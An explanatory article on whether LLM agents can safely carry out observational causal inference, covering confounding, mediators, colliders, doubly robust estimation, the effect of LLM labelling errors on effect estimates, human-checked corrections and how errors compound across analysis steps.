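# Can LLM agents be used safely in causal inference?

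## What causal inference is and which steps an agent can take over

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates how an action affects an outcome, such as how a drug affects survival or how a training programme affects wages. The most trusted method is the randomised trial, which assigns treatment by chance so that treated and untreated people differ at the start only by luck. Trials are expensive and slow, and some would be unethical, so researchers in medicine, economics and business often use observational data instead. These are records of people who did or did not receive a treatment for reasons no experimenter controlled. Developers have recently built software agents on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that do part or sometimes all of this work.

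### Treatment effects and potential outcomes

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a drug lowers mortality among its pneumonia patients, and it has only its own records to go on. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. Each outcome equals 1 if the patient dies within 30 days and 0 if the patient survives. The treatment effect for that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). The records show only one of the two outcomes, because the patient either got the drug or did not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Adding more patients does not solve it, because each new patient is also missing one outcome.

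An analyst can hope to learn only an average effect. The average treatment effect (ATE) is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over a whole population. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same average among patients who share given characteristics, such as severe illness. Invented figures for 1,000 patients illustrate how these averages can differ from what the records seem to show.

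| Patients | With the drug | Died | Without the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

In the bottom row, mortality is nine percentage points higher among patients who took the drug, which makes the drug look harmful. Yet it lowers mortality by 10 points in severe cases and by 5 in mild ones. Doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Severity is a confounder here, a common cause of treatment and outcome, and comparing patients of the same severity removes the distortion. Half the patients are severe and half mild, so the ATE is −7.5 points. Among the patients who received the drug, four in five were severe, so the average effect for them is −9 points. Both figures are correct, but they describe different groups of patients.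 The estimand is the exact statement of which quantity the analysis is meant to estimate, and for whom.

The comparison within severity groups rests on two conditions. Write T for treatment (1 or 0), Y for the recorded outcome and X for the covariates, the other characteristics the hospital measured. Then, for patients with characteristics x:

E[Y(1) | X = x] = E[Y(1) | T = 1, X = x] = E[Y | T = 1, X = x]

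The first equality is unconfoundedness, which means that among equally ill patients, those who got the drug would do as well on it, on average, as those who did not get it. The second holds because the recorded outcome for someone who took the drug is Y(1). The averages on the right exist only if some patients at each severity level took the drug, and the same argument for Y(0) requires that some did not. This condition is called overlap. Analysts check it with the propensity score, the probability of treatment given the covariates, which in the example is 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. If the score were 0 or 1 at some severity level, there would be no treated or no untreated patients to compare at that level.

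Averaging the difference between treated and untreated patients over all values of X then gives the ATE. This reasoning is called identification. It shows that, under stated assumptions, the estimand can be determined from the data. The next step is estimation, in which the analyst computes the number and its uncertainty from a finite sample. More patients help only with estimation, so if identification has failed, a larger sample just narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

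Unconfoundedness is also the condition that no calculation can confirm, because confirming it would require the missing outcomes. If frail patients rarely got the drug and the hospital never recorded frailty, the table above would look the same. *A survey of using EHR as real-world evidence* (2025), which reviews the use of electronic health records (EHR) to find new uses for drugs, states that a database without adequate information on baseline confounders cannot substitute for random assignment.

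An estimate from real records usually can't be checked against the true effect. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) points out that ground truth is available only in simulations and a few rare benchmarks. This limits a person's analysis as much as an agent's. Sometimes a randomised trial of the same question provides the comparison. One American experiment found that job training raised earnings in 1978 by $1,794 on average. When researchers replace its control group with people from two general surveys, the plain difference in means is −$15,205 with one survey and −$8,498 with the other, and a method is judged by how close it gets to $1,794. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that rebuilt randomised trials from observational data, also used the trial results as the decisive check. Where no trial exists, *Integrating RCTs,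 RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) treats the observational result as a hypothesis that still needs confirming.

### Which variables to compare on

Adjusting for everything the hospital measured can bias the estimate of the drug's effect. Suppose the drug works by clearing bacteria from the lungs. Bacterial load on day three is then a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome, and comparing only patients with equal loads on day three hides the benefit. Adjusting for a collider can also cause bias. Suppose a drug-safety register includes every patient who took the drug and every patient who died. All the untreated patients in the register are dead, so the drug looks highly effective even if it does nothing. Being in the register is a collider, a common effect of treatment and outcome, and restricting the analysis to patients in the register creates a spurious association between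 the two.

Analysts record their beliefs about what causes what in a causal graph, also called a directed acyclic graph or DAG, with arrows running from causes to effects. They can then apply fixed rules to the graph to find a sufficient adjustment set, which is a set of covariates that blocks every non-causal route between treatment and outcome while leaving the causal routes open. Analysts have to base the arrows on medical knowledge, theory and plausible assumptions. Data can contradict a graph, for instance by showing an association that the graph rules out, but many different graphs fit the same data.

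Researchers have followed these steps less strictly than textbooks recommend. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health studies published from 1999 to 2017 that used DAGs. Only 21% stated their estimand, and about half reported the adjustment set their graph implied. None reported checking the graph against the data. Language models presumably learned causal inference from published work like this.

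### The steps of an analysis

A full study involves many more decisions than the choice of covariates. The table follows the drug question from start to finish.

| Step | What the analyst does by hand | Can data test the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Fixes treatment, outcome and population, and so the estimand | No; it depends on the decision at stake |
| Target trial | Writes the protocol of the trial that would answer the question | Hardly; records show only whether enough patients fit it |
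| Data preparation | Finds the right tables, links records, dates events, builds the patient group | Largely, by comparing a sample with the original charts |
| Covariates | Draws the causal graph and picks the adjustment set | Partly; data can refute a graph but not confirm it |
| Design | Decides what makes the comparison fair, such as adjustment or a policy change that hit only some hospitals | Partly; the central assumption stays out of reach |
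| Estimation | Writes and runs the statistical code | Largely, on simulated data with a known effect |
| Diagnostics | Checks overlap and whether the groups resemble each other after adjustment | Yes for measured covariates, no for unmeasured ones |
| Subgroups | Looks for kinds of patients in whom the effect differs | Partly; a fresh sample can show whether the difference holds up |
| Report | States the result, its uncertainty and its assumptions | The numbers yes, against the code; the interpretation no |

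A target trial is the randomised trial that would answer the causal question if someone could run it. According to *VirtualTrialHarness*, a Mayo Clinic paper (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), its protocol must specify eligibility, the treatment strategies, time zero, follow-up, the outcomes and the estimand. Time zero, when follow-up begins, is easy to get wrong. If the hospital counts from admission but a patient first receives the drug on day five, the patient had to survive until then to receive it, and that earlier survival is wrongly credited to the drug.

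Much of the labour and many of the errors are in data preparation. The basic part of the Mayo Clinic's record system alone has more than 150 tables and 2,000 documented fields. A doctor's order for a drug and a nurse's record of giving it are stored in different places, and a query on the wrong one runs without an error but returns the wrong patients. Li and colleagues tested how often this happens to agents, using an artificial database of 1,024 tables and 48 runs per system. Their adaptation of HealthFlow, an existing agent, finished without a program error in 41 runs but delivered a completely correct set of patient data in only one. In 23 runs it returned an empty patient group although suitable patients existed. The Mayo team's own system, VirtualTrialHarness, got 44 of the 48 runs right by giving the model written local procedures at the stage where each applied. Because the team built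 both the test and the winning system, the results may overstate that system's advantage, but they still show that code can run without an error and return the wrong data.

VirtualTrialHarness did less well on real requests. For 13 past Mayo Clinic studies, it found 61% of the tables that human analysts had used if it was given the local procedures, and 27% if it wasn't. The analysts' code is an imperfect standard because doctors had revised their requests along the way.

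For a study of a policy change, the tutorial *Causal Inference Part 7* (2026) classifies writing the estimation code, plotting earlier trends and running placebo tests as mechanical. Drawing the graph and deciding whether the design's main assumption is plausible take judgment, and writing the report takes both mechanical work and judgment. This division roughly matches the table's last column and is a fair first guess at where an agent will do well. The Mayo results are a reason not to rely on it too heavily, because a step that looks mechanical can involve a question of meaning, such as whether a prescription counts as treatment.

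### What an agent is and how far people delegate

A language model takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a language model inside a program that lets it plan steps, run code or searches, read the results and continue without a new prompt each time. An agent asked about the pneumonia drug might list the hospital's tables, write a query, find that half the dates are missing, look for another table and try again. Engineers call the surrounding program a harness. It controls which tools and documents the model can use and which checks the model's output has to pass.

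Many systems divide the work among several agents, or have one model play several roles in turn, as VirtualTrialHarness does. *Causal MAS* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which two or more LLM agents cooperate on causal tasks, which it groups into reasoning about cause and effect, discovering a causal graph and estimating an effect. Some systems are pipelines, in which each agent passes its output to the next. In a debate design called MAC, one agent argues for a proposed graph, another argues against it and a third judges. Others work in a loop, such as the Causal Modelling Agent, which proposes a graph, fits a statistical model to the data, checks the fit and revises the graph. For effect estimation, the survey's main example is Causal-Copilot, which takes a dataset and a question in plain English, chooses a method from a library, runs it and writes up the result.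 Bazgir and colleagues think this makes causal analysis accessible to non-specialists, who are also the least able to notice a bad adjustment set.

How much a person delegates matters more for safety than how many agents there are. At the lightest degree of delegation, the model only advises. It suggests eligibility criteria or covariates, and a person decides and does the work, so bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026) tests off-the-shelf models in this role for the design of drug studies.

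At the next degree, the agent runs fixed tools. With Netflix's oci-agent, for example, a data scientist writes the analysis plan, and the agent carries it out in a prepared notebook with vetted statistical code, then criticises the result. It has handled more than 100 analyses a month since its release in June 2026. An agent confined in this way cannot invent a faulty estimator, but it can still apply a sound one to the wrong covariates if the plan names them.

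At the last degree, agents work unattended. In the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich, agents fetch public data, run the econometrics and write the whole paper. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected 981 of these papers in April 2026, along with their scores in a tournament against 41 papers by human economists. The human papers averaged an Elo rating (the scale used in chess) of 1,743 and the AI papers 1,263. With that gap, the higher-rated paper should win about 94% of the time. But the human papers came from top journals and the judge was a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the scores are weak evidence of how the AI papers would compare with an ordinary analyst's work.

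Agents can now keep up with human economists on narrower causal inference tasks. The economist Serafin Grundl gave the same tasks to human economists and to agents running on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and their median estimates were generally similar, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (January 2026) tested an agent with the older models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 on planning, coding and running two analyses of simulated data. The output was impressive but contained errors, and some attempts failed entirely. Agents can clearly get from question to report, but agreement with human economists is limited evidence that their estimates are correct, because both can adjust for the same wrong variable.

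### How much labour agents save

Hardly anyone seems to have timed an observational causal analysis from start to finish, both with and without an agent. The closest figures are estimates. Five Mayo Clinic analysts who had used VirtualTrialHarness estimated that a typical study would take a median of 40 hours of active work without it and 28 hours with it, with a median saving per analyst of 37.5%. The scenario assumed that doctors answer every question immediately. *Agentic AI for Clinical Outcomes Research* reports a much larger gain, 40 to 90 minutes per disease compared with "a minimum of 20 programming hours" for an experienced programmer. However, the paper asserts the 20-hour figure without measuring it, and the output was epidemiological estimates of diseases, not treatment effects. *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (2025)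 describes a design meant to reduce human effort.

*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the hours spent on data preparation, comparing two ways of turning breast cancer records from five Korean hospitals into a research dataset. Physicians working by hand spent about 1,025 hours on 1,366 patients. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2024, physicians spent about 96 hours on 1,734 patients. The abstract gives this as a 91% reduction, but the two jobs differed in size. The manual team filled in 89 variables per patient from the live records, while the model structured 31 from text that another system had already extracted. Each data point took roughly 30 seconds by hand and 6 with the model, a saving of about 80%, and this still doesn't count the automatic extraction.

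Reviewers checked 900 data points per group and found 83 errors in the model's data and none in the manual data. For 47% of the patients who had more than one operation, the model failed to combine the records of successive operations. If cancer stage or type of surgery is a confounder, errors like these carry over into the adjustment.

In related tasks, measured time savings range from modest to very large. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* found that documenting a drug-safety case took 23% less time with the tool, after adjusting for differences between cases. In the randomised trial *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, extracting data from papers on infectious diseases took 27.5 minutes with an LLM and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence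 in evidence synthesis?* reports larger savings for literature reviews, with AI cutting the time by more than half in 17 of 25 studies. But screening abstracts is a poor guide to causal analysis, because a reviewer can settle most disputed cases by reading the paper.

The best-controlled timing data come from reproducing published results, a task closer to the statistics. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and asked each team to reproduce social science results from the original data and code. Among teams that succeeded, those without AI took 79 minutes on average, those with ChatGPT as an assistant took 92, and those that had to leave the work to ChatGPT took 175. The difference between the first two is well within chance. Only 37% of the ChatGPT-led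 teams succeeded, against more than 90% of the others. The journal version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), rightly calls the ChatGPT-led result a probable lower bound on what AI can do, since the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024 and today's agents are far stronger. Nobody appears to have rerun the experiment with current agents on a new causal question, where the teams would have no published number to aim for.

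## How a wrong choice becomes a wrong effect estimate

When an agent picks the wrong covariates, the code still runs and prints an estimate with a confidence interval, and the output looks just as it would if the agent had chosen well. We can see the error by using simulated data, where the true effect is known.

### Leaving out a confounder

Suppose a larger hospital has records of 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild pneumonia cases. Its doctors gave the drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Without the drug, 40% of severe patients and 10% of mild patients die, and the drug lowers each death rate by 5 percentage points.

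| Patients | With the drug | Died | Without the drug | Died | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 280 (35%) | 200 | 80 (40%) | −5 points |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) | −5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 290 (29%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | +13 points |

An agent that leaves out severity compares 29% mortality with the drug to 16% without it and reports that the drug raises mortality by 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.6 points. An agent that compares patients of equal severity and averages the two differences finds the true effect, a 5-point reduction in mortality, with an interval of about ±4.2 points. The wrong analysis has the narrower interval because it pools 1,000 patients on each side, while the adjusted analysis depends on two groups of only 200, the untreated severe patients and the treated mild ones.

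The width of the interval reflects precision, which is how much the estimate would vary across random samples of patients. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the truth. More data improve precision but don't reduce bias. With 200,000 patients, the unadjusted analysis would put the harm between 12.6 and 13.4 points. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, call such estimates "precisely inaccurate". Chance findings are a separate problem in small samples, and they multiply when an analyst searches many subgroups.

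Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives a formula for the probability that a 95% interval contains the true value when the estimate has bias b and standard error s:

Φ(1.96 − b/s) − Φ(−1.96 − b/s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no bias, the interval contains the true effect 95% of the time. Leaving out severity moves the estimate from −5 to +13, a bias of 18 points. In a sample of about 80 patients, the standard error is roughly 9 points, so the interval contains the true effect about half the time. With 2,000 patients, the standard error is 1.8 points and the interval practically never contains it.

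The 18 points follow from the omitted-variable bias formula. Suppose the outcome depends on the treatment T and a confounder U in this way:

Y = α + τT + γU + noise

A regression of Y on T alone then estimates τ + γδ instead of τ, where δ = Cov(T, U)/Var(T). For a yes-or-no treatment, δ is the average of U among the treated minus its average among the untreated. The death rate is 30 percentage points higher for severe patients than for mild ones on the same treatment, so γ is 30. Severe patients make up 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated, so δ is 0.6. The bias is 30 × 0.6 = 18 points, so the regression estimates an effect of −5 + 18 = 13 points instead of −5.

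Omitting a strong predictor of death doesn't bias the estimate if doctors ignore that predictor when they prescribe, because δ is then zero. The formula also gives the direction of the error. If frail patients die more often but rarely get the drug, γ is positive and δ is negative, so an analysis that omits frailty makes the drug look better than it is.

Leaving out a covariate can still improve an estimate in a small sample by making it more precise. *A comparison of full model specification and backward elimination of potential confounders* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) measures this trade-off by the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Omission helps only if the squared bias it adds is smaller than the reduction in variance, and that reduction shrinks as the sample grows while the bias does not. In the paper's illustration, the two are equal at about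 60 observations. In the severity example, the squared bias is more than 270 times the reduction in variance.

They also tested backward elimination, which starts from a full list of covariates and automatically drops those with weak statistical links to the outcome. It beat the full list in fewer than 3% of 3,960 simulated scenarios, and never by more than 3%. The starting lists contained no mediators or colliders, but an agent that draws up its own list may include some.

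### Adjusting for a mediator or a collider

Suppose next that the hospital gives out the drug by lottery, so nothing confounds the comparison. The drug works only by clearing bacteria from the lungs. By day three the lungs are clear in 70% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. Whether or not they took the drug, 10% of patients with clear lungs die, and 30% of the others do. Mortality is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16% with the drug and 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22% without it, so the drug saves six of every hundred patients treated.

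Now the agent adds the day-three result to the adjustment set. Among patients with clear lungs, the death rate is 10% in both treatment arms, and among the rest it is 30% in both, so the estimated effect is zero. The day-three result is a mediator, and adjusting for it has removed a real benefit from the estimate, even though the treatment was perfectly randomised. Because the result predicts death very well, a procedure that ranks covariates by predictive power would put it near the top.

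A variable's name often doesn't show whether it is a confounder or a mediator. Inoue and colleagues give the example of obesity in studies of physical activity. Obesity from before the activity can be a confounder, while obesity that results from inactivity is a mediator. Many datasets record weight only once, at the start of the study, when obesity and inactivity have both been developing for years. An agent given a column called "BMI" can't tell which role it plays without knowing the dates, and sometimes not even then. For such cases, Inoue and colleagues mention the advice to report results both with and without adjusting for the variable.

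A collider does the opposite damage and creates an effect where none exists, as in the drug-safety register. In a simple regression, an analyst can calculate the size of the false effect exactly. Let T and Y be independent standard normal variables, so that the true effect of T on Y is zero, and let S = T + Y + e, where e is standard normal noise. For a known S and T, the sum Y + e must equal S − T. Since Y and e vary equally, each accounts on average for half of that sum:

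E[Y | T, S] = (S − T)/2

A regression of Y on T and S therefore gives T a coefficient of −0.5. With 2,000 observations, the 95% interval around this false effect is about ±0.038, compared with ±0.044 for the correct regression without S. The wrong regression also explains half of the variance in Y, while the correct one explains none. An agent that chose between them by either fit or precision would choose the wrong one.

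An analyst can also condition on a collider without listing it as a covariate. Restricting the data amounts to adjustment, as it did with the register, and Hartwig, Feeney and Davies (2025) point out in *D-separation for applied researchers* that dropping records with missing values is also a restriction. Suppose doctors order more laboratory tests for patients on the drug and for patients who are very ill. Having complete test results is then a common effect of treatment and illness, so a routine line of code that deletes incomplete rows biases the comparison.

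Some variables are both mediators and colliders. If unrecorded frailty also makes patients clear bacteria more slowly, those whose lungs are still infected on day three despite the drug are an especially frail group. Comparing them with infected patients who never had the drug can make a helpful drug look harmful.

### What doubly robust estimation protects against

Analysts can adjust for covariates by modelling the outcome or by modelling who gets the treatment. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) combines the two. Let ê(X) be the estimated propensity score, and let m̂₁(X) and m̂₀(X) be the predicted outcomes with and without the treatment. The estimator is the average over all patients of

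m̂₁(X) − m̂₀(X) + T × [Y − m̂₁(X)]/ê(X) − (1 − T) × [Y − m̂₀(X)]/[1 − ê(X)]

The first two terms predict each patient's treatment effect. The other two correct the predictions using the difference between each patient's actual and predicted outcomes. If patients of a certain kind rarely get the drug, the ones who do are given more weight, because each represents many similar patients who didn't get it.

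Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts 29% mortality for everyone on the drug, while the propensity score is correct. The prediction is 6 points too low for severe patients and 24 points too high for mild ones. After weighting, the two groups count equally, so the average correction is (6 − 24)/2 = −9 points, and estimated mortality on the drug becomes 20%. The same calculation raises estimated mortality without the drug from 16% to 25%. The difference is −5 points, which is the true effect despite the large errors in the outcome model.

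A little algebra shows why. Write e, m₁ and m₀ for the true functions, and assume that unconfoundedness holds given X and that the analyst fitted the models on separate data. At a given X, the expected error in the outcome with treatment is

(m̂₁ − m₁) + (e/ê)(m₁ − m̂₁) = (e − ê)(m₁ − m̂₁)/ê

Doing the same for the outcome without treatment and subtracting gives the bias of the whole estimate:

bias = E[ (e − ê) × { (m₁ − m̂₁)/ê + (m₀ − m̂₀)/(1 − ê) } ]

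The method's bias depends on the product of the errors in the propensity and outcome models. That product is zero if either model is right, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust, and it is small if both are slightly wrong. If each model had captured half of severity's influence in the example, the bias would have been about 6 points instead of 18.

If both models leave out severity, AIPW gives no protection. The propensity model then assigns every patient a score of 0.5, although the true score is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones. The outcome model predicts 29% with the drug and 16% without it. For severe patients, the formula gives a bias of 0.3 × (0.06/0.5 + 0.24/0.5) = 0.18. For mild patients, both factors change sign, so the product is again 0.18. The overall bias is therefore 18 points, the same as if the agent had not used AIPW.

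An agent can easily omit the same confounder from both models in a doubly robust estimator, because statistical software commonly passes one list of covariates to both. More flexible machine learning models don't fix this, since the original models may already fit the supplied variables perfectly. Double robustness covers mistakes about the shape of a relationship between recorded variables, but not the omission of variables the analyst never supplied. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) notes that unmeasured confounding can remain even after careful adjustment, which is why analysts also calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

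### When a language model supplies the data

The examples so far have assumed that the recorded values are correct. But agents also produce data by turning clinical notes, news reports or job adverts into columns, and a wrong value can distort the effect estimate as much as a wrong covariate list. In the severity example, suppose a model reads each patient's severity from the notes and makes random mistakes. The agent then adjusts for severity, as it should, using the model's labels.

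| Severity labels that are correct | Adjusted estimate (truth: −5 points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | −5.0 |
| 99% | −3.9 |
| 95% | −0.2 |
| 90% | +3.4 |
| Severity ignored | +13.0 |

When the labels are 95% accurate, the estimated benefit almost disappears, and at 90% the drug looks harmful. This happens because each labelled group mixes severe and mild patients, and the severe patients in each group are still more likely to get the drug. An error rate near 10% is realistic for at least one older model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 9% of the checked data points wrong in the Korean breast cancer records. The bias is large in this example because the confounding is strong.

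If the model labels the outcome, the pattern of its errors can matter more than their number. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient notes and three annotators that look for a drug's side effects. The drug's true coefficient was 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was 94% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and hardly any among the others. Its estimate was 0.37, which made the drug look safer than it was. A third, also 94% accurate, missed mainly the side effects of untreated patients and produced an estimate of 1.43.

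Randomisation doesn't prevent this. Yang and Wang also had eight language models re-mark pupils' essays from a randomised trial of a reading programme. The estimated effect was 0.44 using human markers' scores, but ranged from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B) using the models' scores. The marks from gpt-oss-120B correlated best with the human marks, but another model's marks gave an effect estimate closer to the human one.

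In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with human labels and once with each model's. The conclusion was wrong in about 31% of cases for the best models and about 50% for the smallest. Conclusions drawn at random would have been wrong about 62% of the time. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none, missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed, and reversed another 4%. Even when the conclusion was right, the size of the difference was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

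These figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct, and they cover comparisons between groups, which need not be causal. The models tested came from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma families and are well behind today's. The risk fell with capability, so current models probably do better, but the gains were already slowing. For Llama 3.1, the risk fell only from 37% to 32% between the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On one task, even labels that scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

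Farahat studied the remaining case, where the model labels the treatment. He used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to classify 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. About 95% of the jobs it marked as remote were remote, so checking a sample of those would have reassured an analyst. But it missed 55% of the jobs that employers listed as remote, and those paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs it identified. It tended to miss remote work when it was mentioned only once, deep in a long advert, and long adverts are generally for better-paid jobs. The model's labels gave an estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs of 0.086 log points, or about 9%, while the employers' own data gave 0.150.

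### Correcting the labels with a human-checked sample

Researchers can repair much of this if people label a random part of the data. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a correction that replaces each model label g with

g + (S/π)(Y − g)

Y is the human label, S is 1 for texts that a person has read and 0 for the rest, and π is the probability that the researcher picked the text for reading. If people read one text in ten, each error they find counts ten times, because it also stands for nine texts nobody read. Like AIPW, the formula adds a weighted correction to a prediction. The true propensity score of a drug in hospital records is unknown, but here the researcher drew the sample and so knows π exactly. The error in π is therefore zero, which makes the product of the two errors zero, and the correction removes the bias however bad the model's labels are.

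Farahat applied the same idea to the job adverts. A person and a language model read 650 of them without seeing the salary, including many that Qwen had not marked as remote. The corrected pay gap was about 0.14, close to the figure from the employers' data, which the correction had hardly used. Its 95% interval ran from about 0.08 to 0.19, which included the uncorrected estimate of 0.086. The width of the interval depends mainly on how many adverts the readers check, and labelling more adverts by machine would not reduce it. *Causal Inference with Multiple Misclassified Exposures* (2026) takes a similar approach to AIPW. Its estimator relies on the verified records to get the right answer and uses the error-prone ones only to gain precision.

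Correcting an LLM's labels with human ones again trades lower bias for higher variance. Wang and Li tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on three collections of texts. For reports of protests, regressions on Claude Sonnet 5's uncorrected labels had a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. Correction with 450 human labels raised the error to 4.1 points, because such a small sample adds chance error. Human labels alone gave an error of 5.2 points. But correction produced trustworthy 95% intervals, which contained the right value 93% to 95% of the time across all the tests.

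Baumann and colleagues found less benefit from corrections. In their tests, corrections sharply reduced false discoveries but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than simply mixing human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model led to fewer wrong conclusions (about 20%) than any combination of human and model labels. Wang and Li measured how far estimates were from the correct coefficient, whereas Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance.

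How many records people should read is also open to dispute. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, suggest that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. Given Farahat's calculations, a fixed percentage seems to be the wrong rule, because the number needed for a given precision doesn't depend on how many texts the model labels. With Qwen's labels alone, people would need to read 2,100 to 3,000 adverts to get a standard error of 0.03 on the pay gap among remote jobs. That is 6% to 8% of this collection, but it would be well under 1% of a million adverts. As Wang and Li acknowledge, no correction of this kind can remove an error that the human labels share.

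### How errors build up across steps

An agent that runs a whole study makes many such choices. If five steps are independent and the agent gets each right 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting all five right. For all nine steps from question to report, the chance would be 39%. To have a 90% chance of getting five steps right, the agent would have to get each right about 98% of the time.

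The 59% is a rough guide because some mistakes barely move the estimate and real errors are rarely independent. An agent that mistakes a prescription for a dose taken will probably date the start of treatment wrongly, choose covariates to fit that date, and repeat the mistake when it describes the result. Without independence, five steps that are each right 90% of the time can all be right anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time. When errors cluster, more analyses are free of them, but the faulty ones contain several errors that are consistent with each other. A reviewer who compares the code with the plan and the plan with the report therefore finds no discrepancy.

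Rerunning the analysis helps catch random errors, but not errors the model repeats every time. Suppose a model picks the right adjustment set 90% of the time and its errors are independent across runs. The majority of five runs is then right 99% of the time. But if the model always gets the same tenth of questions wrong, say because it has learned a common mistake from published studies, the majority is still right only 90% of the time, and all five runs agree even when they are wrong. Averaging the estimates likewise reduces the variation between runs but leaves the shared bias, just as a larger sample of patients reduces random error but not bias.

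A language model can give consistent readings across runs and still often disagree with a person. In Farahat's study, the model read one set of job adverts twice, with and without the salary, and its two readings agreed on 93% of them. The model and the person agreed on only 67% to 73% before they settled their differences. Most of those differences were about what counts as remote work, and comparing two runs of the model would have missed most of the disagreement.

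A different model is a better check than a second run of the same model, because models differ in their mistakes. Yang and Wang found that even leading models with similar scores disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But models can also share errors. In the reading trial, all eight models put the effect below the 0.44 calculated from the human markers' scores.

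## Choosing which variables to adjust for

An agent can choose covariates by reading each column's name and description and deciding whether the variable is a confounder. It can also draw a causal graph and have a fixed algorithm derive the adjustment set from it. With either method, it can search the literature for evidence of whether a variable is a confounder or which way an arrow should point. Researchers often combine these methods. *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus* built its first graph by combining clinical expertise and a literature review with causal links that GPT-4 proposed from the variable labels alone.

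### From a causal graph to an adjustment set

The standard rule for reading an adjustment set off a graph is the backdoor criterion. A path is any route along the arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A backdoor path from the treatment T to the outcome Y is one that begins with an arrow pointing into T. A set of covariates Z meets the criterion if

1. Z contains nothing that T affects, directly or through other variables, and
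2. Z blocks every backdoor path.

Z blocks a path in either of two cases. The path may contain a variable in Z that is not a collider on that path, or it may contain a collider such that neither the collider nor anything it affects is in Z. If both conditions and overlap hold, then

ATE = Σ_z { E[Y | T = 1, Z = z] − E[Y | T = 0, Z = z] } × P(Z = z)

In the pneumonia example, severity affects both the drug and death. The only backdoor path is drug ← severity → death, and adjusting for severity blocks it. If an agent reverses one arrow to drug → severity, the backdoor path disappears and severity becomes a mediator. The algorithm then returns no covariates to adjust for, which is correct for this graph. With the larger hospital's records, this error changes the estimate from −5 points to +13.

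The recorded values alone can't show which graph is right, because both graphs connect every pair of variables and so imply no independence that the data could contradict. Dates can show which is right, because the drug can't have affected a severity score that doctors recorded before the first dose. Algorithms that search data for causal structure also have to be given information about timing. In *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a study of liver disease, researchers had to forbid all arrows into age and sex because the algorithm otherwise returned arrows that contradicted the order of events.

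Knowing when each variable was measured does not always tell an agent whether to adjust for it. Suppose wealthy patients are more likely to get the drug and to have seen a specialist before admission, while frail patients are more likely to have seen a specialist and to die. This creates the path drug ← wealth → specialist visit ← frailty → death. The visit is a collider, so the path is blocked as long as the agent does not adjust for the visit. Adjusting for the visit alone opens the path, and also adjusting for wealth or frailty closes it again. Whether it is safe to adjust for the visit therefore depends on which other variables the agent adjusts for. An agent that judges one column at a time cannot account for this, and it would probably call the visit a confounder because it comes before the treatment and correlates with both the drug and death.

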